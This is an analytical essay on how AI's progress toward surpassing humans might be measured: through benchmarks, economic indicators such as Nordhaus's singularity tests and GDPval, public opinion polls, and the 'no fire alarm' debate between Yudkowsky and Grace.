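- speed

By this measure GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Bostrom described the same weakness when he compared AI to a recruit who is always on their first day.

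The main objection is to adding the components up. A system with full marks on nine of them and zero on long-term storage would score 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI, but it would forget every patient and customer as soon as a session ended. Multiplying the components instead would give the same system a score of zero, which seems too harsh for a machine that could do a lot of useful work. How much one missing ability matters depends on the job, so no formula can settle it.

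The theory behind the list may not suit machines either. In people, the ten abilities tend to go together, so an adult who does well on a short vocabulary test will probably do well at other mental work. An AI can have an excellent vocabulary and no lasting memory, so its test scores are a much poorer guide to the abilities the tests leave out.

### Benchmarks and public markers

Benchmarks compare machines with people much more fairly than companies or wars do, because researchers can give both sides identical tasks and repeat the test as often as they can afford to. However, the people tested are seldom the best. Beating the median ARC-AGI-3 player is like beating an average club member at chess. It is also easier to tell how much of the result is due to the machine, since nobody steers it once the test begins, although the software around the model can account for much of its score.

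The result is harder for outsiders to check than the Riemann proof, because ARC Prize has to hide most of its games to keep them out of training data. The public must therefore trust the organisers, which is reasonable when they are independent and less so when a company marks its own model.

An AI system doesn't need permission to take a test, so a benchmark can show that AI diagnoses better than doctors years before any law allows it to treat patients alone. Benchmarks are therefore most useful in the fields where a public marker is least likely to appear.

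The great weakness of benchmarks is that the public barely notices them. Anyone can play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but few people outside the field have heard of them, and most couldn't understand a FrontierMath question. As with the Turing test, there was no famous person for the machine to beat. When the best score rises from 63 to 81 per cent, a lay person can't tell whether the improvement is small or historic.

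### Five hundred decisions in a row

Even a reader who understood the scores could overestimate how well a machine would run a hospital or a company. In a real organisation, one bad decision can ruin earlier work. Most benchmarks mark each task separately, so a failure on one has no effect on the next. Vending-Bench, the simulated year of running a vending business, is an exception.

Suppose a system makes 500 independent decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible error. A benchmark that tested the decisions one at a time would score the system at 99 per cent, but its chance of making all 500 without such an error is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. After only 69 decisions, it would be more likely than not to have made one.

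| Chance of an unrecoverable error per decision | Average score on single decisions | Chance of 500 decisions without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 95% |

A saturated benchmark can't distinguish between these systems. The one that is right 99 per cent of the time would get a perfect score on 43 questions in about 65 per cent of attempts (0.99<sup>43</sup>). Researchers would need thousands of questions to tell it reliably from the one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

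If the system, a colleague or a customer notices nine out of ten of these errors in time to correct them, the chance of an unrecoverable error falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent per decision, and the chance of getting through all 500 decisions without one rises from 0.7 to 61 per cent. Human managers surely make more than one mistake in a hundred decisions, but their organisations survive because people can correct mistakes. A shop can return unwanted candles, and a nurse can query a strange dose before giving it. An AI that makes frequent errors but always notices them could therefore be a better manager than one that rarely makes errors but never notices them, though it would do worse on a benchmark that accepts only the first answer.

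The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. If a system's mistakes come from a few blind spots, they will cluster in some runs and other runs will have none, so more than 0.7 per cent of runs will finish safely. But the same blind spots make recovery harder, especially when the system's supervisor shares them, as the AI manager of Anthropic's AI shopkeeper did.

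## How economic measures compare

Economic measures reflect mistakes that a benchmark would miss, because a company that makes 499 good decisions and one ruinous one still goes bankrupt. Some people therefore propose using the economy to judge whether machines have surpassed humans. If they had, output would grow much faster, businesses would need less labour to produce it, and more of the income would go to the owners of machines. By late 2026 the American economy showed some of these signs, but the clearest ones began long before today's AI.

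### Growth of 10, 20 or 30 per cent

In February 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when a company announces its own AGI milestone, it is "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%". This was a rough figure, since in the same answer he also mentioned 7 per cent, and 5 per cent after inflation for rich countries. The economist William Nordhaus chose a higher threshold of 20 per cent a year, and in 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called growth above 30 per cent "explosive".

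An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly the rich countries' rate | 35 | 1.2 times |
| 10%, Nadella | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
| 20%, Nordhaus | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
| 30%, Davidson | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

If the economy grows 2 per cent a year, someone might see it double twice in a lifetime, whereas at 30 per cent a child would see it double twice before starting school.

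An economy can grow by 10 per cent a year without AI. China's grew at about that rate for three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. The whole world can't catch up like this, so Nadella's threshold is more convincing for the world than for one country. A single year of such growth would still prove little, because output can rebound sharply after a recession.

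### The $100 billion clause

OpenAI and Microsoft once tied AGI to profit. They needed a definition because some of Microsoft's rights under their partnership would change when OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison recounts a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that an undisclosed agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

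Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it measures intelligence poorly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A company could reach the same total by selling a useful but limited chatbot to enough people. It could also build a machine that outdid every human and earn very little, if competition from equally good machines drove the price down. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued, before OpenAI earned the money, about whether it had reached the threshold.

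OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms before anyone had to decide whether AGI had been reached. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced another revision. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and OpenAI's payments run through 2030 whatever technical progress it makes. Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that this removes the AGI condition. The two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had tried a profit figure and an expert panel as tests for AGI before they chose a fixed end date for the payments.

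### Nordhaus's six tests

Growth thresholds can identify an economic singularity only after it has arrived. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for earlier signs of a singularity, by which he meant a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make economic growth speed up rapidly. He worked out what a growing economy would look like as it approached that point and compared this with American statistics.

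In his model, businesses produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The growth rate of output is:

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = α(*g*<sub>A</sub> + *g*<sub>K</sub>) + (1 − α)*g*<sub>L</sub>

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, *g*<sub>A</sub> is the rate at which capital becomes more efficient, and *g*<sub>K</sub> and *g*<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of capital and labour. Suppose capital's efficiency improves by 10 per cent a year, the amount of capital grows by 3 per cent and labour doesn't grow. Output then grows by 5.2 per cent a year if capital's share is 40 per cent, and by 10.4 per cent if it is 80 per cent. The economy can also use the extra output to build more capital, which raises growth again. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion has a similar loop, except that machines design other machines rather than produce the output that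 pays for them.

Capital's share of income will rise only if businesses can easily replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is above 1, capital increasingly replaces labour as it gets cheaper, and its share of income approaches 100 per cent. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and growth slows however good computers get. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10 per cent more efficient each year. Growth took about 70 years to become explosive. Wages eventually soared too, although workers' share of total income shrank towards zero.

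He derived six tests from this model. The figures below come mainly from a draft he circulated before publication, which used data to about 2015. The last column gives the assessment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which kept three of his tests.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found | His verdict | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution above 1 | About 1, with too much uncertainty to say which side | Ambiguous | Left out, as hard to estimate regularly |
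| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | Neutral |
| A rising capital share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital had fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative | Left out, because it might fall in a singularity |
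| A rising share of information capital | Rising slowly | Positive, but over a century away | One strong and two mild indicators |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | No sign of it in industries outside information technology | Negative | Left out, for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". A rise in capital's share doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, and he noted that some of the rise might come from housing or measurement errors.

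In Nordhaus's simulation, the acceleration became obvious once capital's share passed 80 per cent, which he expected around 2100 if the share rose 0.47 percentage points a year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving 47 per cent for everything else. If the figures are comparable, the remaining 33 points would take 70 years at the same rate, which moves the forecast only to about 2096. The record low is roughly where Nordhaus's old trend would have put labour's share.

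The obvious objection to this forecast is that it extends a slow trend in a straight line, while a singularity is by definition a break in the trend. If machines suddenly became able to improve themselves, earlier economic data would contain little sign of it. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, accepts the tests as evidence against an early singularity and, on economic arguments alone, would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 per cent, but still gives an early one a meaningful probability. That seems right, because the tests are useful for telling whether a transformation has begun but much less useful for ruling out a sudden one.

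### What the newer data show

Stanford's tracker uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests and measures such as interest rates, electricity generation and energy use. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The Lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Even the two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. For each indicator, the researchers simulate the values they would expect if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 level. A recent average above 80 per cent of those values counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 per cent counts as strong. An indicator that has risen steadily since before 2010 can therefore get a strong rating without speeding up. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are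 continuing old upward trends.

The most informative indicator may be one that Nordhaus didn't use. It is the share of spending on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making computers without human labour at any stage, which is the nearest thing in the economic statistics to machines reproducing themselves. The share has been flat or slightly falling.

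Productivity looks better than it did when Nordhaus wrote. Output per hour in American business has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune. The 3.6 per cent in its headline is an annualised rate, meaning productivity would rise by that much if the third quarter's pace lasted a full year. It actually rose by 2.1 per cent over the previous 12 months.

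Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks AI is now contributing to productivity growth. In a Financial Times article quoted by Fortune (2026), he estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025 and argued that the economy was leaving the phase in which companies invest in AI without seeing much return. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Measured productivity falls at first because companies spend money and time on training, software and new procedures, and the benefits come later.

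Revised figures weaken Brynjolfsson's case. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives productivity growth as 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025. Growth slowed while AI spread, and the latest 12-month figure is lower still. His own lab also rated productivity as neutral in July. AI may still have contributed, because growth might have slowed even more without it.

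Luck, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, doubts that technology explains any of the improvement. He looks at multifactor productivity, the part of growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. He calculates that slower growth in labour input is enough to explain the whole increase, which leaves technology's contribution slightly negative. Businesses may have got more out of their existing staff for a while, as they often do when they stop hiring. He cites as support a separate measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts for how hard businesses are working their staff and machines.

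Spending on AI can also raise GDP before anyone uses the technology productively, though by less than the amount spent. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports, so buying $1 billion of imported chips adds $1 billion to investment and subtracts $1 billion for imports, leaving GDP unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) concludes for this reason that the data-centre boom has contributed less to American growth than headline investment figures imply. Once the centres are running, the services they sell should also add to GDP. But the boom reflects what investors expect of AI, and those expectations could be wrong.

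### Nilsson's employment test

National statistics combine the effects of AI with those of everything else in an economy. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more direct economic measure. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs people are paid to do. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

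Nilsson's lecture slides on the employment test list jobs ranging from financial examiner and computer programmer to housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. This range makes the test hard to pass, because a machine that could do all the office jobs would still have to do the physical ones. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the test as more demanding than one that requires a robot to earn a university degree the way human students do.

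A machine that could do 95 per cent of the tasks in every job, but never the last 5 per cent, would score zero on this test because it could not do any whole job. Yet it could do most of the work in the economy. The same difference between tasks and occupations separated the expert forecasts by more than half a century.

Jobs also change over time. Machines now do most of what farm workers did in 1800, but people moved into work that didn't exist then. Economists describe this as a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones. If Nilsson's list always included the newest jobs, a machine could improve every year without raising its score. Scores from different years would be comparable only if the list were fixed in advance.

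### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In 2025 two groups of researchers built tests close to Nilsson's idea, though only for work done on a computer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. The researchers work at OpenAI, which sells some of the models they tested, but a competitor's model got the best result.

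Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, basing them on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A typical task would take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the machine's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 per cent of its work rated as good as the human's or better.

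That result counts ties in the model's favour, so it is further from parity with experts than is often claimed. A model as good as the experts would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, and its wins and ties together would exceed 50 per cent. If 10 per cent of comparisons were ties, parity would be 55 per cent. The judges also agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and some could probably recognise a model by its style, such as the frequent dashes in the output of OpenAI's models.

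*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reported a much lower score. It used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game development. Human judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

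| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tasks | Experienced professionals, from their own work | Freelancers, from projects they had done for pay |
| Who judged | Experts in the same occupation | Human evaluators taking a client's view |
| What counted as success | As good as the expert's work, or better | A finished project that a client would accept |
| Typical human time | 7 hours on average | About 29 hours on average |
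| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Length alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose a machine has a 47.6 per cent chance of doing a seven-hour piece of work well enough, and a 29-hour project requires it to get about four such pieces right. Its chance of completing the project is 0.476<sup>4</sup>, or about 5 per cent. GDPval also leans towards documents, while many of the freelance projects require a video or a three-dimensional model, which one visible fault can make unusable.

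GDPval also gives the model the context it needs for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real workers often have to find out what the task is, and that models did worse when the instructions left out some of the context. They excluded work that depends on talking to other people, confidential information or unwritten knowledge. A score of 100 per cent would therefore show that AI could produce excellent work when someone else had defined the task, but not that it could hold the job.

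Both scores are more than a year old and come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so they are weak evidence of what AI could do at the end of 2026. The gap between them still matters because a journalist could quote only GDPval and report that machines had nearly caught up with professionals, or quote only the Remote Labor Index and report that machines could do almost none of professionals' work.

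### How much people use AI at work

An AI system can affect the economy only if people use it, and most workers still use it lightly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that about 13 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI every day, and that it was involved in 5.7 per cent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. Even if it made those hours 30 per cent more productive, total output would be only about 1.7 per cent higher (0.057 × 0.3). A gain of that size, built up over several years, would be very hard to find in national statistics.

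Researchers disagree on whether use of generative AI is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites two surveys in which the share of Americans using it for work kept rising towards 50 per cent and one in which that share fell. The surveys define use differently, and someone who asked a chatbot one question last month may count as much as someone who uses it all day.

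The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found only modest overall differences in employment between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has done noticeably worse in the most exposed occupations. It has also done worse where people use AI to automate tasks, but not where they use it to assist their own work. This is consistent with AI replacing some junior staff. But this age group held only 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the sample, and the correlation could have other causes, such as companies hiring too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopping.

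### Slow companies or overrated machines

AI test scores can rise much faster than economic output because companies take a long time to reorganise. When factories first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to drive the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Nadella gave Patel an office example. Before spreadsheets and email, a company like his made its forecasts by fax and memo. The new tools made a big difference when staff edited a shared file instead of passing paper around. He expects the same slow change in procedures with AI.

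Bottlenecks are a separate problem that better management may not solve. Suppose writing code is 30 per cent of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. If AI wrote the code instantly, the same team could release at most about 1.4 times as many programs (1/0.7). Nordhaus found that Americans spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest. This lowered overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but it would matter more if computing became almost free while haircuts and childcare did not.

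Restrictions on what an AI is allowed to do can also limit output. An AI that prescribes as well as a doctor adds little to a health system if a doctor still has to approve each prescription.

Sceptics think the simpler explanation is that AI is less able than its scores suggest. If a program could do a $100,000 job for $1,000, they argue, many businesses would find a way to use it, so the weak productivity figures are evidence of limited ability. This argument has some force for jobs that need no licence. It is weaker for 2026 than for 2024, because models have improved so quickly that a company that tried one two years ago and gave up may not know what current ones can do.

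New companies could help decide between these explanations, because a company built around AI has no old procedures to change. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, such companies should grow faster and need fewer staff than established competitors in the same business. If the machines are overrated, AI mistakes should cause the same problems in both. The AI-managed shop and café were new businesses, and their problems were mostly forgetting and bad ordering, which favours the sceptics. But they were two small experiments with models that are now out of date, and nobody had tried to make them as profitable as possible.

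### Compared with a single feat

Economic change matters to people in a way that a chess match or a proof does not, and it is hard to fake on a large scale. An AI company has much less control over a country's GDP than over which test results it publishes. Even Suleyman's million-dollar test is easier to game than national income, because one lucky online shop could pass it.

Economic impact doesn't measure whether machines have surpassed the best humans. A machine can transform the economy by being cheap and good enough, as the tractor did, though no one thought it was smarter than a farmer. A machine can also surpass the best humans at something with no immediate practical use, as happened with the Riemann proof, which was beyond what any mathematician had managed.

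Economic evidence also arrives late and gets revised. The US government first estimated that the economy had added 584,000 jobs in 2025, then cut the figure to 181,000. The revision helped persuade Brynjolfsson that productivity had surged. Nobody could name the day such a surge happened, and even economists who study the figures full time disagree about whether AI caused it.

That disagreement would matter less if growth became fast enough. Five years of 10 per cent growth would make the world economy 61 per cent larger, and no recovery, building boom or revision to the statistics could plausibly explain that. But most people would have seen the change in their pay, prices or jobs long before economists had five years of data.

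## What the public believes and what changes its mind

In the summer of 2026, 17 per cent of Americans said that AI could think better than humans, and 52 per cent said that it could think better than Donald Trump. Few pollsters ask for such comparisons. Most ask whether people are worried about AI, and people can worry about it without thinking it superior to humans.

### Smarter than whom?

In January 2025 Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 500 American adults who used language models. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of respondents thought the models were smarter than themselves, including the 26 per cent of respondents who chose "a lot smarter". Another 18 per cent thought the models were about as smart as themselves.

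The survey also asked whether models would surpass human intelligence "in the most important ways" within ten years, and 53 per cent thought this likely. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) reports that only 261 people answered that question, so the margin of error is 7 percentage points and the true figure could be a little under half. Both results leave out people who didn't use language models, nearly half of all adults. If none of them thought the models smarter than themselves, the 49 per cent of users who did think so would be only about 25 per cent of adults.

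YouGov, a polling company, has since put similar questions to samples of all adult citizens. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adults between 29 May and 1 June whether AI could currently "think and reason better or worse than humans". YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* describes a poll, held from 16 to 20 July, in which 1,110 people compared AI with particular kinds of people and with public figures.

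| AI compared with | AI better | AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (May–June) | 17% | 43% |
| The average person (July) | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor (July) | 30% | 29% |
| The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (July) | 23% | 27% |
| Donald Trump (July) | 52% | 19% |

Question wording probably explains at least part of why the public seemed twice as impressed with AI after seven weeks. "Humans" can bring to mind the best humans, while "the average person" sets a lower standard. Some answers also reflect what people think of the person or group named. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump, and supporters of each party were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than the other party's supporters than to say it was smarter than their own.

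Respondents may also disagree about what thinking is. The share who rated AI above the average toddler exceeded the share who rated it below by only 45 points, so many people did not rate it above one. Some of them may not accept that a program thinks at all. In the earlier poll, 83 per cent agreed with a statement that AI doesn't feel joy or pain and doesn't know from within what love or work means. Someone who agrees with that statement could call AI worse at thinking and still accept that it solves harder problems than they can.

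Questions about specific tasks avoid some of this confusion. In July, 44 per cent said AI was better than people at answering factual questions and 18 per cent said it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, and for creativity 25 and 37 per cent. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* set a higher standard by comparing AI with professionals, but asked about ten years ahead. It found that 57 per cent expected AI to be better at translating, 44 per cent at creating software and 32 per cent at diagnosing illness. In another round, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 26 per cent expected it to be better at visual art. These answers suggest that a machine-written novel would surprise more people than a machine translator, and so might change more minds.

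The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what Americans knew about current systems. Many correctly said that AI could not run a successful company, but just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people. The first answer is consistent with what happened to the AI-managed shop and café. A profitable AI-managed business would therefore contradict what many people now believe, as a singularity moment needs to do.

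The poll question closest to such a moment came on 21 November 2026, the day after Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked about problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" solve. Few other polls name a task and compare AI with the best people at it. But the question was whether AI "will be able to" solve such problems in the future, so someone who thought AI was still far behind could answer yes.

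The timing also limits what the answers could show. Many respondents would have seen only the first, cautious reports, such as Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, which said other mathematicians had yet to check the proof. Even a large majority answering yes wouldn't show that the proof had persuaded anyone, unless YouGov had asked the same question before the announcement and fewer people had said yes then.

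### Worry and pace

Pollsters ask about worry and the pace of development much more often. The table combines results from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Fox News, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) and Quinnipiac's second AI poll of the year. It also includes three more results on pace, from the May-June poll described above, an earlier Economist/YouGov poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

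| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Pace of AI | 63% "too quickly" |
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | 1,004 registered voters | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Reported 14 May | Americans | Pace of AI | 71% too fast |
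| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | Pace of AI | 65% "too quickly" |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, in Scripps News | Reported 8 October | Americans | Pace of AI | 64% "too fast" |

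None of these questions was about whether AI is better than people at anything, but the Economist/YouGov poll of May and June covered both pace and ability. In that poll, 65 per cent of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 17 per cent thought it reasoned better than humans, so at least 48 per cent held the first view without the second.

People may fear AI without finding it useful. In the Fox News poll, 59 per cent of voters in households with incomes below $50,000 were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control, and 61 per cent of the same group said it was of little or no use in their daily lives, so at least a fifth must have said both. The two answers are compatible because the question about control asked what AI might eventually do.

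AI doesn't have to surpass people for them to worry about their jobs either, since an employer can replace someone with a program that is slightly worse but much cheaper. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People can also think highly of AI's abilities and welcome it. In YouGov's July poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats both to rate AI above most of the public figures and to expect it to be good for society.

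The worry polls therefore don't show that the public thinks machines have overtaken people. The large majorities who want a human involved in reading their medical scans, or who oppose military AI, don't show the opposite either.

### Personal use

The simplest explanation for why people rate AI highly is that they use it. In YouGov's July poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity than those who rarely or never used it. The age differences are consistent with this. In the May–June poll, 21 per cent of adults under 45 said AI reasoned better than humans, compared with 14 per cent of older adults (YouGov, 2026). Pew found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT.

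This doesn't prove that use changes minds, because people who are already impressed by AI have more reason to use it. Researchers could test whether it does by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access to AI and some help with it for a few months, then asking the whole group the same questions.

Using AI may raise people's opinion of what it can do, but it doesn't seem to make them like it more. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, but that 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Jobs are a partial exception. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older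 people to expect AI to reduce employment, and suggested that familiarity might be the reason.

Some people also come to trust chatbots for reasons that have little to do with ability. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reports that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models, and that these users have formed bonds of connection and trust. People can trust a chatbot as they would a friend, without thinking it cleverer than everyone else.

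Personal use is also a poor source of singularity moments because it changes opinions gradually. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes in January and for help with a tax form in June may think much more highly of it by the end of the year but be unable to say when their opinion changed. Most use is also undemanding. Searching for information was the most common purpose in Pew's survey, at 42 per cent of adults, and a person who only looks things up will rarely see what the best systems can do.

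### After a visible mistake

Regular users also see AI make mistakes, and one line of research suggests that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In some, participants had to use application data to predict how well business students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or a person's.

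Participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Any model of something as uncertain as a student's career will make errors, and participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar errors. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. People may want a human to read scans alongside the AI for a similar reason.

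Later experiments found the opposite preference. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had people estimate something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their estimate. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

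The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, whereas the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments appeared after people had watched an algorithm make errors. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people also trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, which fits the low marks that YouGov's respondents gave AI for creativity.

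It is less clear how well findings about simple statistical models apply to chatbots. In Elon University's 2025 survey, 23 per cent of the users who were asked said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information from a language model, yet 70 per cent of users were satisfied with the models' accuracy. These users seem to tolerate errors, but the survey couldn't include people who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake, who would be the most averse to them.

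If the effect does carry over, it would affect some candidates for a singularity moment more than others. Once a proof has passed the checks, no later blunder by the same system can undo it. A shop or hospital makes decisions every day, so even an excellent AI manager would keep making mistakes that reporters could describe. Visitors to the shop in San Francisco, for example, remembered the candles. An AI hospital with the lowest death rate in the country would still lose some patients through errors that a doctor would have avoided, and each of those deaths could affect public opinion more than the overall death rate.

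### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that people look to one another before they react. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room, and 75 per cent of those who were alone reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of the groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a lone student, about 98 per cent of groups would have done so (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>). Only 10 per cent of students reported the smoke when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

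According to Yudkowsky, each student tries to look calm while checking whether the others are alarmed, sees only calm faces and stays put. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. He points out that it works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, since most alarms are false.

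In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person acts only after a certain number of others have, and a small change in one person's threshold can change what the whole group does. For example, 100 people might each be willing to say publicly that machines have surpassed humans only after enough others have said so. One needs nobody else, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first speaks, the second follows, and soon all 100 have spoken. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first person speaks and nobody follows. A pollster would struggle to tell the two groups apart, because their private views are almost identical. An event that everyone sees, and sees others taking seriously, could lower many people's thresholds at once.

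Yudkowsky doubted that any event would change the public's mind about AGI before it arrived, partly because even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Expert forecasts of the Riemann proof were wrong in the same direction. People who wait for an agreed signal before they take AGI seriously may therefore wait until it is too late.

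Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, replied in 2021 in "Beyond fire alarms". She doubted that embarrassment explains most of the paralysis in such groups. A student who sees two others ignore smoke may reasonably infer from their calm that it is harmless. That inference is mistaken, but it has little to do with saving face. She also argued that people often act on dangers without a single agreed alarm, and that many smaller things, such as an authoritative report or respected people speaking openly, can make concern acceptable.

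Their disagreement has practical consequences. If people mainly fear embarrassment, more evidence won't help much until something makes it safe to speak. If they mainly take their cue from what others seem to believe, better evidence and more visible opinions should change minds gradually. Anonymous polls offer a rough test, because people answering online have little reason to be embarrassed. If many privately thought that machines had surpassed humans, the polls should show it, but in May and June only 17 per cent said that AI reasoned better than people. So embarrassment doesn't look like the main obstacle to believing that machines are superior. Yudkowsky's argument is about acting on danger, though, and it is more plausible there. About two thirds of Americans already told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, so the missing element may be confidence that others will act too. Even then,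 Grace could answer that people can see from published polls how many others share their concern.

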